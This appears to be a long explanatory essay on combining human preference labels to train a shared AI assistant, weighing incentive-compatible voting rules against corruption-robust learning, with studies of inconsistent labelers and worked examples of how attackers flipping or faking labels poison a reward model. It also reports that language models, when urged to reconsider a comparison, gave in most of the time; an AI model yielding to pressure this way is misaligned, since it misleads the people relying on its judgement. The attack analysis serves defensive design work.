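A majority vote between two candidates, for example, is strategyproof only for voters who care only about which of the two wins. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) gives the Israeli election of 2001 as a counterexample. By its account, Israeli Arabs preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed away from the polls to punish Barak for mistreating them, which helped Sharon. They cared about more than who won, so the proof that voting for one's preferred candidate is always best didn't apply to them.

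Payments don't stop such people either, because they only put a price on changing the output. Suppose we add an output C, worth nothing to anyone, to the example of the three labelers whose honest reports produce B. If labeler 1 claims that C is worth 100, the VCG learner produces C and charges labeler 1 a payment of 3, which is what the other two lose. A saboteur who is willing to pay 3 can therefore get C, and a labeler who types 100 by mistake gets the same output and the same charge.

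Careless labelers can also decide the result. Suppose eleven labelers train an assistant with the Pessimistic Median, and one feature is length. Four want shorter answers, three want longer ones, and four don't read the answers at all. If those four pick at random, each one's fitted weight on length is equally likely to be positive or negative. If we ignore the learner's caution, the assistant's answers then get longer in 5 cases out of 16, although most labelers with a preference want them shorter. If the four always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the vote is seven to four and the answers always get longer. The incentive guarantee still holds for the seven labelers who have a preference.

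### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of such answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is, both on scales that run up to 100. The team collected pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median labeler was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. PRISM's overall rate is much lower than its median labeler's, presumably because a few people who scored many similar pairs were far more consistent than the rest.

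Similar items aren't identical, so some of these differences may be reasonable. In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, though, the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt, and the scores were 35 points apart on average. One person scored a chatbot's reply to the word "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", which are answers from people with no opinion. They attributed another 14 to opinions that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These shares describe only scores that already conflicted, so they don't show how many labels in general lack a preference.

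The inconsistency is also biased in one direction, so collecting more labels would not average it out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Leaving out the less consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Because the halves are equal in size, leaving one out moves the average rating by only half the difference between them, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13 points as the effect.

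Developers would struggle to screen out these people, because demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer could instead give less weight to labelers who contradict themselves, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would produce a better reward model. This weighting would also reward faking certainty, since a labeler who always gives the same answer looks perfectly consistent.

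Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected. After ten of the comparisons, participants were asked to explain their choice, but in four of those ten they were shown the reply they had not picked as if they had picked it. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant picked a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, then was shown the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

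Participants counted as noticing the switch only if they mentioned it when giving reasons. By a looser standard, 40% showed some awareness of it. The result suggests that a developer can't detect tampering by asking people to confirm their own labels. It also suggests that many preferences between two replies are weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The result doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary labels are false, because nobody switches the answers in ordinary labeling.

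Wu also measured how false labels affect a reward model by flipping labels at random in a training set of 160,800 comparisons. The average reward gap between the better and the worse reply halved at 16% false labels in a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% in one with 2 billion. For a true gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts halving at about 24%, so both models behaved roughly as predicted. This damage barely shows in the usual check, accuracy on new comparisons, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model when 10% of the labels were flipped.

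The damage also depends on which pairs are flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu's explanation is that most of the learning comes from close calls. The experiments on simulated robots described earlier assumed instead that errors on the clearest pairs do the most harm, so which errors matter most may depend on the task.

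Language models could replace inattentive people, but they have a similar weakness. Wu asked fifteen models, none from the current generation, to compare replies and then told them that they had picked the one they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider it, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

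Corruption-robust learning covers errors of this kind, because its bounds hold regardless of why a label is false. But if even one label in twenty reflects no preference, ε is 0.05, far more than Mandal and colleagues' bounds allow with 1,000 features.

### Rules that do both

A rule that handles sabotage and carelessness as well as self-interest must limit the effect of false reports and give nobody a reason to make them. The table compares six ways of combining eleven reports, each of which can be any number, or a vector for the geometric median. The middle column shows how many arbitrary reports it takes to move the result without limit.

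| Rule | Reports that can move the result without limit | Can a labeler gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | Yes |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one report from each end | 2 | Yes |
| Geometric median, in two or more dimensions | 6 | Yes |
| Dictatorship of one fixed labeler | 1 (the dictator) | No |
| Median on one scale | 6 | No |
| Constant result, whatever the reports | None | No |

The mean gives neither guarantee. The trimmed mean and the geometric median limit the damage from a few bad reports, but people can still gain from some lies. Under a dictatorship, nobody can gain by lying, but one careless or malicious dictator ruins the result. The constant rule gives both guarantees but is useless because it ignores what people want.

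The median on one scale is the only rule in the table that gives both guarantees and still depends on people's votes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that it is the one-dimensional case of the geometric median, which picks a single central point and loses the incentive guarantee as soon as people vote on two things at once.

The eleven votes on detail have a median of 5. An attacker who rewrites two of them can move the median only as far as 4 or 6. With three rewritten votes, the attacker can move it as far as 3 or 7, and with five, as far as 1 or 9, which is still within the range that honest people asked for. An attacker who controls six votes has a majority and can choose any result. The trimmed mean is less stable, because two rewritten votes can move it to 3.44 or 6.56 even if votes must lie between 0 and 10.

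A developer can make the median harder to move by adding fixed votes that no person cast, which Moulin's theorem allows. If the developer adds two fixed votes of 5, the rule takes the median of thirteen votes, and an attacker needs seven people instead of six to set the result to any value. Each further pair of fixed votes at 5 raises that number by one. With ten fixed votes, an attacker needs all eleven people, and with twelve the result is always 5, which is the constant rule. Adding fixed votes also makes the rule less responsive, because a sincere majority needs the same extra people to set the result.

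The developer can also make the rule harder to move in one direction than in the other. If the rule returns the fourth-lowest vote, four attackers can push the result down as far as they like, but pushing it up as far as they like takes eight. For any rule that returns the vote at a fixed place in the order, these two numbers add up to twelve, so adding protection in one direction reduces it in the other.

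None of this helps when most of the labelers are wrong in the same way. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) models evaluators whose scores equal the true reward plus a personal bias plus noise. Some are truthful, some reward whatever the system already tends to do, and some penalize good behavior. If the average score favors the wrong action, a learner that successfully maximizes that score loses a constant amount of true reward at every step, however long it trains. Methods that estimate each evaluator's reliability from agreement with the others also fail, because the majority looks reliable.

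In their remedy, the learner occasionally checks the evaluators' scores against something outside the labels that it can verify, such as a fact or a safety constraint, and cuts the weight of evaluators whose scores were far off. Suppose eight of ten evaluators are biased, and each check cuts their weight by 10% relative to that of the truthful two. The biased group starts with four times the truthful group's weight and has about 2% of it after 50 checks.

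Ghasemi and Crowley prove that biased evaluators lose influence in this way if the truthful ones agree more with the checks on average. They also argue that an evaluator can keep influence only if any bias they have is small, but this assumes that the check is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. If the checks cover only facts and safety rules, an evaluator can answer those questions correctly, lie about everything else and keep their influence. And when people disagree about taste, there is nothing to check their answers against.

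### False labels and false labelers

In the vote on detail, each person gives one report, so an attacker corrupts either all of a person's input or none of it. Preference learning estimates each person's wishes from many labels, so an attacker can corrupt a few labels from everybody. The median's breakdown point is a fraction of labelers, but the attacker Mandal and colleagues describe can rewrite any fraction ε of the comparisons, whoever made them.

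Suppose eleven labelers each compare A and B 100 times, and each values A at 0.3 more than B. Each picks A about 57 times, so each labeler's fitted gap is about 0.28. If an attacker rewrites every label from five of the labelers, 45% of the data is false, but the median gap is still 0.28 because six labelers are untouched. If the attacker instead flips eight labels from A to B for each of six labelers, only 4.4% of the data is false, but those six now appear to pick A 49 times each. Their fitted gaps and the median fall to −0.04, so a learner that chooses by the sign of the median switches from A to B.

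To resist both attacks, a learner needs a robust fit for each labeler as well as a median across labelers. Even using both would not help in this example, because an indifferent labeler would also produce a split like 49 to 51. Near a tie, each percentage point of flipped labels moves the estimated gap by about 0.04, so eight flips in 100 can hide any preference gap smaller than about 0.3. A robust fit could do better only if the labeler's other comparisons contradicted the flipped ones.

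Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Mandal and colleagues prove a joint guarantee for this combination. The first paper's model has no attacker who flips selected labels, and the second paper's model has no separate labelers.

A counting argument suggests how a joint guarantee might work. If an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of all labels and everyone contributes equally, at most a quarter of the labelers can have more than 4ε of their own labels corrupted. With eleven labelers, 100 labels each and ε = 0.02, the attacker can flip 22 labels, so at most two labelers can have more than eight flipped. A median of the eleven labelers' fits tolerates two that are wildly wrong, and a robust method would have to handle up to eight flips in 100 for each of the other nine.

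Turning this into a theorem would be hard for at least two reasons. First, each labeler's data would have to meet the conditions that the robust bounds place on the whole dataset. With 1,000 features, those conditions allow far fewer than eight false labels in 100. Second, the robust fit might weaken the incentive guarantee. The incentive slack η of the Pessimistic Median shrinks only because each fit approaches what the labeler reported, but a trimmed fit overshoots even on honest labels. With many features, this distortion could give a weakly held preference the wrong sign. A labeler could then gain by answering falsely to correct it, however many labels the learner collected.

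Even if an attacker can corrupt only whole labelers, the median limits changes in the weights better than it limits changes in the policy. Suppose 520 of 1,000 labelers want more of a feature and 480 want less. An attacker who corrupts 21 of the 520 can reverse the majority. The median weight may hardly change, but its sign flips, and if the achievable policies form a box, the learner moves the feature from the top of its range to the bottom.

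### Equilibria that allow for faulty players

Well before RLHF, economists and computer scientists studied groups in which some people respond to incentives and others behave unpredictably. Eliaz calls the unpredictable ones faulty. The planner and the other players know that at most t of the k players are faulty, but not who they are or what they will do. A fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium is a list of recommended actions a*, one for each player, such that

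$$g(a_i^*,\, a_{\text{rest}}^*,\, a_M) \;\succeq_i\; g(a_i,\, a_{\text{rest}}^*,\, a_M)$$

for every player i, every other action a_i, every set M of at most t other players, and every combination of actions a_M that those players might take. Here g is the rule that turns actions into an outcome, a*_rest is the recommended actions of everyone else outside M, and ⪰_i means that player i likes the first outcome at least as much as the second. In words, a player who isn't faulty does best to follow the recommendation whatever up to t others do, as long as everyone else follows it. With t = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With t = k − 1 all the others may do anything, so following the recommendation is a dominant strategy, and if the recommendation is to report one's true preferences, the rule is strategyproof.

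A strategyproof rule therefore meets this definition for every t, but one faulty player can still cause a bad outcome. Eliaz's example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, but a faulty bidder who bids far too much wins the item even when someone else values it more.

For this reason, Eliaz defines fault-tolerant implementation by two conditions. The outcomes of the fault-tolerant equilibria must be exactly the ones the planner wants, given the players' true preferences. The outcome must also remain one the planner wants when up to t players deviate from an equilibrium in any way.

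If the planner wants the median of people's true settings, the vote on detail fails both conditions. It fails the first because all eleven players voting 10 is a fault-tolerant equilibrium for up to four faulty players, and its outcome is 10 instead of 5. Even if four players depart from 10, no other player can change the result alone. The vote fails the second condition because two faulty voters can move the result from 5 to 6.

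Eliaz proves that with k ≥ 3 players and t < k/2 − 1, a planner can implement any choice rule that satisfies no veto power and t-monotonicity. No veto power requires the rule to select an outcome whenever at least k − 1 players rank it at the top. The t-monotonicity condition applies when the rule selects an outcome c for one set of preferences but not for another. It requires that, for some outcome b, there is a group of at least t + 1 players who all like c at least as much as b under the first set, and that at least one of them prefers b to c under the second.

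With eleven players, the theorem allows up to four to be faulty. No mechanism can implement a dictatorship with even one faulty player, because dictatorship violates a weaker form of t-monotonicity that Eliaz proves is necessary.

The mechanism in the proof would be hard to use with labelers. Each player announces everybody's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If at least k − t players announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and the outcome suits those preferences, the planner adopts it. If exactly k − t − 1 players do so, the other t + 1 can overrule them, but only if they all propose the same alternative and none of them would gain from it under the preferences the majority announced. In every other case, the player with the highest number chooses. With eleven players and t = 4, seven who agree can settle the outcome, but if only six agree, the other five can overrule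 them under those conditions.

The mechanism relies on players knowing one another's preferences, but labelers don't know each other's. The planner also has to know t, much as a robust learner has to know ε. Eliaz notes that a mechanism designed for one value of t may fail for a smaller one.

Eliaz also suggests interpreting the faulty players as a minority with unknown preferences, provided that everyone else has the same preferences. Corruption-robust learning usually assumes these shared preferences too.

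Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, consider people who cooperate as well as people who misbehave. They call a list of recommended strategies a* c-resilient if no coalition C of up to c players can change its strategies in a way that benefits any of its members. Writing u_i for player i's expected payoff, b_C for the coalition's new strategies and a*₋C for the strategies of everyone outside it, the condition is

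$$u_i(a^*) \;\ge\; u_i(b_C,\, a^*_{-C}) \quad \text{for every } i \in C.$$

This is stricter than requiring that a coalition can't benefit some members without hurting others, because it also rules out gains that do hurt other members. Abraham and colleagues use the stricter condition to cover a player who controls several computers in a network, or who can threaten or bribe others. The median meets the looser condition but not this one. If the person who wants 6 has someone who wants 4 vote 10, the median rises from 5 to 6, which helps the first person and hurts the second.

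They call the recommendation t-immune if no group T of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever the group does:

$$u_i(a_T,\, a^*_{-T}) \;\ge\; u_i(a^*) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T.$$

Immunity is a demanding requirement when people who disagree share one policy, because a report that changes the policy will usually hurt someone. In the vote on detail, if the person who wants 1 votes 10 by mistake, the result rises from 5 to 6, and everyone who wants 5 or less is worse off.

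To combine the two ideas, Abraham and colleagues call a recommendation (c, t)-robust if, for every coalition C of at most c players and every separate group T of at most t players,

$$u_i(a_T,\, a^*_{-T}) \;\ge\; u_i(b_C,\, a_T,\, a^*_{-(C \cup T)}) \quad \text{for every } i \in C.$$

The coalition then gains nothing by deviating, whatever the players in T do. With c = 1 and t = k − 1, this is the dominant-strategy condition again. The paper presents t-immunity as the case with c = 0, but the inequality compares only coalition members' payoffs, so it requires nothing when the coalition is empty, and immunity has to be imposed separately. Abraham and colleagues add that their results hold for a stronger version in which the players in T can't affect the other players' payoffs.

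The players in T need not be hostile. Abraham and colleagues mention file-sharing networks, where self-interested users would share nothing. In studies of the Gnutella network, almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of the responses. Generous users, like hostile ones, depart from what the designer expects.

Their main results concern secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret among k players so that any m of them, but no fewer, can reconstruct it. They assume that each player's payoff depends only on who learns the secret and that nobody prefers not to learn it. They prove that if c < m ≤ k − 2c, there is a c-resilient procedure that needs no trusted third party and takes two rounds on average. Enough honest players remain to recover the secret even if every coalition member sends false shares.

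If t players may also behave arbitrarily, the condition becomes roughly c + t < m ≤ k − 2c − 2t. With eleven players, a coalition of two, and one player who behaves arbitrarily, m can be 4 or 5.

The same techniques let players jointly compute a function of their private information, such as the median of their votes, without a trusted party. But this works only for functions that self-interested players could already compute honestly with a trusted party, so the procedure doesn't itself give them a reason to report truthfully. When t players may enter false inputs, Abraham and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is right for some set of inputs that differs from the true one in at most t places. If three of the eleven votes on the level of detail may be altered, any median from 3 to 7 would count.

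## Choosing a guarantee for a shared AI

A developer can rarely get both full corruption robustness and full incentive compatibility, so the choice depends on which false labels the system is likely to receive. The developer can work out much of this before training from facts about the labelers.

### Do labelers care, and can they see how to gain?

An incentive guarantee doesn't help with labelers who never use the finished system, because they gain nothing by changing its policy. If labelers do care about the policy, the developer has to ask whether they can work out how the learner uses their labels.

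Experiments on voting suggest that people quickly learn to exaggerate but rarely discover complicated lies. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) put 120 participants into groups of five and had each group divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had a target division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Under one rule, which averaged the five proposals, participants who knew only their own target and saw only each round's result proposed honestly about 21% of the time in the first round and about 2% in the fifth.

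The other rule, which is not strategyproof, took the median proposal for each project and rescaled the three medians to add up to 100. With one set of targets, honest proposals would give the projects 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get that by proposing 35, 35 and 30, because lowering the third project's median raises the other two projects' shares after rescaling. No participant in that position found such a proposal, even when the screen showed everyone's targets.

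Faking certainty about a preference seems easier for labelers than pretending to care about headings, so if they misreport at all, a developer should expect false certainty first.

The same researchers found much less misreporting outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, invited 510 students to vote in groups of 17 on how to split €100 per group between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. In theory, almost everyone should vote 0 or 100 under the mean, but the votes under the two rules did not differ detectably. Afterwards, 5 of the 74 people who voted under the mean and 6 of the 66 who voted under the median said they had not voted for what they really wanted. Four of the five under the mean had shifted their vote in the direction that would help them, given how they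 expected others to vote.

These students voted once, without practice or personal payment, and the figures rely on their own reports of how honest they were. People who rate answers every week and then live with the result may behave more like the laboratory participants. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) studied such a setting with a custom music player, varying what users knew about the recommendation algorithm and how their actions affected later recommendations. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said that they already adapt their behavior to steer recommendation systems. Some ignore content they like because they don't want too much of it later. A music feed serves one person, so these users weren't steering a shared system against other people's preferences, but they were considering how their feedback would affect later recommendations.

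### How many labelers, and how many share the temptation?

If k labelers contribute equally, each supplies 1/k of the data, so whether a robust bound is informative depends largely on the number of labelers. Trimming and strategyproof rules both do more damage the more the labelers' true preferences differ.

The developer also has to ask how many labelers would gain from the same kind of lie. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) tested this with 135 students in groups of five, who voted for a number from 1 to 100 in up to 80 rounds. Each student had a target and earned more the closer the group's number came to it. Students could see one another's targets and watch the votes change until time ran out. The table gives average distances in points on this scale. The trimmed mean dropped the highest and the lowest vote.

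| Rule | From a vote to the voter's target | From the group's result to the honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.3 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes lay at one end of the scale. Trimming barely reduced the exaggeration, and the small difference between these two rules in the first column could be due to chance. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), concludes that voters keep polarizing their reports under all but the most extreme trimming. Hurley and Lior (2002) also compared trimmed means in groups where some members vote strategically, but they used a computer simulation that assumed strategic voting instead of observing it.

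In all of these experiments, participants voted on numbers or budgets under a rule they knew. A labeler who compares two chatbot answers usually knows less about the rule and rarely sees what a label changed. The results therefore apply to labelers who understand the system well, such as the staff of a company that trains its own assistant.

Finally, the guarantees apply to reports rather than people, so if one person can open many accounts, neither 1/k nor ε describes what that person can do. The table applies these questions to three systems.

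| | 1,000 paid raters | Assistant shared by five departments | Open public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they care about the policy? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Can they work out how the learner uses labels? | Seldom | Yes, by asking | Organized groups can |
| One participant's share of the data | 0.1% | 20% | Unknown |
| Would many share the temptation? | No, but many may share an error | Yes | Yes |
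| Can one person hold several accounts? | Only if hiring is careless | No | Yes |

### 1,000 paid raters

Raters who never use the system mostly care about their pay and their time, so errors will outnumber strategic misreports. Corruption-robust learning therefore fits this case better, though its value depends on whether the errors are biased in the same direction.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 raters don't read the answers. If they pick at random, a pair that careful raters split 73 to 27 in favor of the better answer comes out at about 68 to 32. If they always pick the more confident-sounding answer, and that is the worse one, the split is 58 to 42. In that case, the pooled labels favor the worse answer whenever careful raters favor the better one by less than 62.5 to 37.5.

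The proofs cover little of this. With 1,000 features, a single rater whose labels are all false exceeds what Mandal and colleagues' bound under uniform coverage allows. With ten features, the bound allows an ε of up to 0.08. A developer with a large reward model therefore has to rely on experiments like the one on reliability weighting, where the flips were random, although the errors of 200 hurried raters might all be biased in the same direction.

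With robust learning, this developer loses some accuracy on clean labels and the views of sincere minorities, and does not correct a common misreading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They suggest repeating items across sessions to find raters who have no view, and rewording items to find views that people make up on the spot. Neither check detects someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person's answers are consistent. A robust learner that assumes one true reward would treat the rarest reading as corruption, so the developer has to fix the instructions.

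An incentive guarantee for the policy would add little here, but the developer should avoid paying raters in a way that creates a new incentive, for example by giving them a bonus for agreeing with other raters.

### An assistant shared by five departments

One department supplies 20% of the labels, so ε is 0.2 and a bound that grows like √ε is about 0.45 before constants. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is nearly half the largest possible loss, and the constants push the bound above 1. Under the weaker coverage conditions, the robust learner of Mandal and colleagues is not guaranteed to improve on its reference policy at this ε, even with a single feature.

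An incentive guarantee fits this case better because departments know what they want, use the result every day and can ask how the training works. Store managers in the Zara example are in a similar position, and Hossain and Shah write that there is substantial evidence of widespread manipulation there.

The developer can begin by reducing what the departments share. If each department cares only about the answers its own staff receive, the assistant can follow the preferences of whichever department is asking. No department then gains by misreporting, because its labels affect only its own answers. The departments still share some settings, such as how formal the assistant is with customers.

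An example by Louis and colleagues, rescaled to 0–100, shows how different rules would handle such a setting. The five departments want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. In the equilibrium, no group of departments can gain by changing its reports together, which rules out outcomes such as everyone reporting 0 under the trimmed mean.

| Rule | Honest result | Equilibrium result | Sum of the five distances from the targets | Largest distance |
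|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 40 | 145 | 45 |
| Trimmed mean | 35 | 33 | 138 | 52 |
| Median | 25 | 25 | 130 | 60 |

The last two columns show the equilibrium result. Heavier trimming brings the departments closer to their targets on average but leaves the one that wants 85 further from its own. The 2023 paper by Louis and colleagues also finds that, in general, heavier trimming raises the average payoff and lowers the minimum payoff. The median makes honesty each department's best choice, but most of the loss falls on the department that wants 85, even if the setting matters far more to it than to the others.

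With only five departments, the median also protects poorly against a careless or hostile one. Three false reports are needed to move it without limit, but one can move it a long way within the range of the others. If the department that wants 5 reports 100 by mistake, the median jumps from 25 to 65, while the mean would move only from 39 to 58. In a larger group, the reports near the middle would usually lie closer together, so one mistake would matter less.

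Where strength of preference matters, VCG charges are a practical alternative, because departments have budgets to pay them from and the version by Sun and colleagues would need only five extra training runs. But VCG is vulnerable to joint exaggeration, which matters more here because five department heads who meet every week can easily agree on what to report.

Randomizing the choice of output, as McSherry and Talwar do, helps much less with so few participants. With five departments, keeping the gain from lying below about 0.04 means that an output all five rate at 1 can be only about 1.1 times as likely as one all five rate at 0. Exact strategyproofness can also reduce welfare, and over unrestricted preferences the 1/k limit allows a loss of up to four fifths of the best welfare.

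A developer might instead keep an ordinary learner and measure how much a department could gain by lying. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, automated searches for the most advantageous lie can stop at a mediocre one and understate the gain. Rules that looked incentive compatible in training have failed when researchers searched harder. The largest gain found is therefore a lower bound on the incentive slack η, and a small value is weak evidence that departments have little to gain by lying.

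### An open public consultation

People who choose to take part in a consultation usually care about the outcome, and organized groups can study the rule and tell their members how to answer. If registration is open, some participants may also hold several accounts. The consultation therefore needs both corruption robustness and incentive compatibility, and neither guarantee works until the developer limits each person's influence.

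Under the median, someone with ten accounts does best by voting their true preference from all ten. The rule is still strategyproof in that sense, but each extra account can pull the result towards its owner, by an amount that depends on the other participants' votes. Suppose 1,000 real people vote honestly on the level of detail, from 0 to 10, and 100 false accounts all vote 10. If the rule takes the lower of the two middle votes when the number of votes is even, the false accounts move the result from the 500th-lowest honest vote to the 550th.

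| What the 1,000 real people want | Mean, before and after | Median, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 4 to 6 | 5 → 5.45 | 5 → 5.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 5 → 5.45 | 5 → 5.5 |
| Half want 2 and half want 8 | 5 → 5.45 | 2 → 8 |

The median resists false accounts when people broadly agree, but does worse than the mean when they are divided into camps. In the last row, a single false account could move it from 2 to 8. The mean, unlike the median, gives real participants a reason to exaggerate. In the middle row, if all of them exaggerated skilfully and took the false votes into account, the result would settle at about 5.24, even closer to 5. But participants who kept voting honestly would lose influence to those who exaggerated.

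Drawing one participant at random and following that person's preference is also strategyproof, and it limits the 100 false accounts to a 9% chance of deciding the outcome, however divided the real participants are. But if a false account is drawn, the attacker gets exactly what they want. Drawing again for each question spreads that risk over many small decisions, which makes sense for questions of style but not for rules about dangerous requests.

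A developer who wants a median or a separate vote on each question should therefore first make sure that each person votes only once. Identity checks do this, but they reduce privacy and may put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Alternatively, the developer can invite a random sample of the public, so that opening extra accounts achieves nothing. However, many people don't respond to invitations. Only 140 of the 510 students whom Puppe and Rollmann invited completed the vote on the workshop and the garden, and guarantees about the reports don't cover people who never sent one.

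Even if each person gets only one vote, a campaign can recruit many real people to report a view they don't hold, and their labels look just like those of sincere supporters.

### Which threat is realistic?

Supporters of worst-case robustness argue that it makes a theory of motives unnecessary. A strategic misreport is one of the changes an adversary could make, so a bound that holds for every change also holds for strategic ones. The bound still holds if labelers are careless, spiteful or wrong about their own interests. Classical incentive theory relies on strong assumptions of rationality that people violate in practice, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes. Strategyproofness also reduces accuracy when everyone is honest. Hossain and Shah report a result by Chen and colleagues that any strategyproof rule for linear regression has, in the worst case, at least twice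 the mean squared error of least squares.

This argument is right about welfare as long as the false reports stay under the cap, but they exceeded it in the experiment with groups of five. Most votes under the mean and the trimmed mean lay at the ends of the scale, so a rule designed for one bad vote in five received three or four. No ε below one half would have covered that, and the developer couldn't have known the right value in advance because it depended on the rule.

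The damage was also much smaller than a worst-case analysis would predict, since an adversary controlling the same votes could have chosen almost any number. Most participants exaggerated, but the results were only 8 or 9 points from the honest ones on a scale of 100, because people who wanted a higher number largely offset those who wanted a lower one. The results were closer to the equilibrium prediction, which had a weight of 77% in a regression, than to the honest result, which had a weight of 23%. For a group of people with opposing interests, the strategic model predicted both how many would misreport and how much harm they would do better than the worst-case model did.

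Others argue that people normally act strategically in any shared decision. People who label data for a system that they and others will use are in effect voting on its behavior. The behavior of the laboratory groups, the store managers and the users who manage their own music feeds supports this view. The evidence against it comes from people with less at stake or less practice. In the campus vote, fewer than one voter in ten admitted to misreporting, and paid raters have less reason to misreport than those students did.

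The strategic view also overstates what an incentive guarantee achieves, because removing the reason to lie did not make people honest. Under the median, students whose targets were the highest or lowest in their group still voted 18.6 points away from their targets on average, compared with 18.7 under the mean. They could almost never affect the result, so an honest vote was no better for them than a false one. Students with the middle target, whose votes usually decided the result, were off by only 2.8 points. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, only 19% of proposals under the rescaled median were honest, although honesty would have been among the best choices for most participants if the others were honest too.

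A strategyproof rule can therefore produce the right result from labels that are mostly false. This is fine if a developer uses the labels once, under that rule. But developers often keep preference data and train later models on it. If they switch to a learner that averages reported rewards, the false labels that the median made harmless will distort the result.

A developer can test which account fits before choosing a rule. Cen varied what users knew about the algorithm and what they stood to gain from steering it, and the same design would work for labels. The developer could tell a random half of the labelers that their answers will train the assistant they use, tell the other half that the answers are for research, and give both halves the same comparisons. If the first half answers more consistently on close calls, the cause could be exaggeration or closer attention. A few questions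 with known correct answers would help separate the two, because closer attention should improve those answers too, while exaggeration should not change them.
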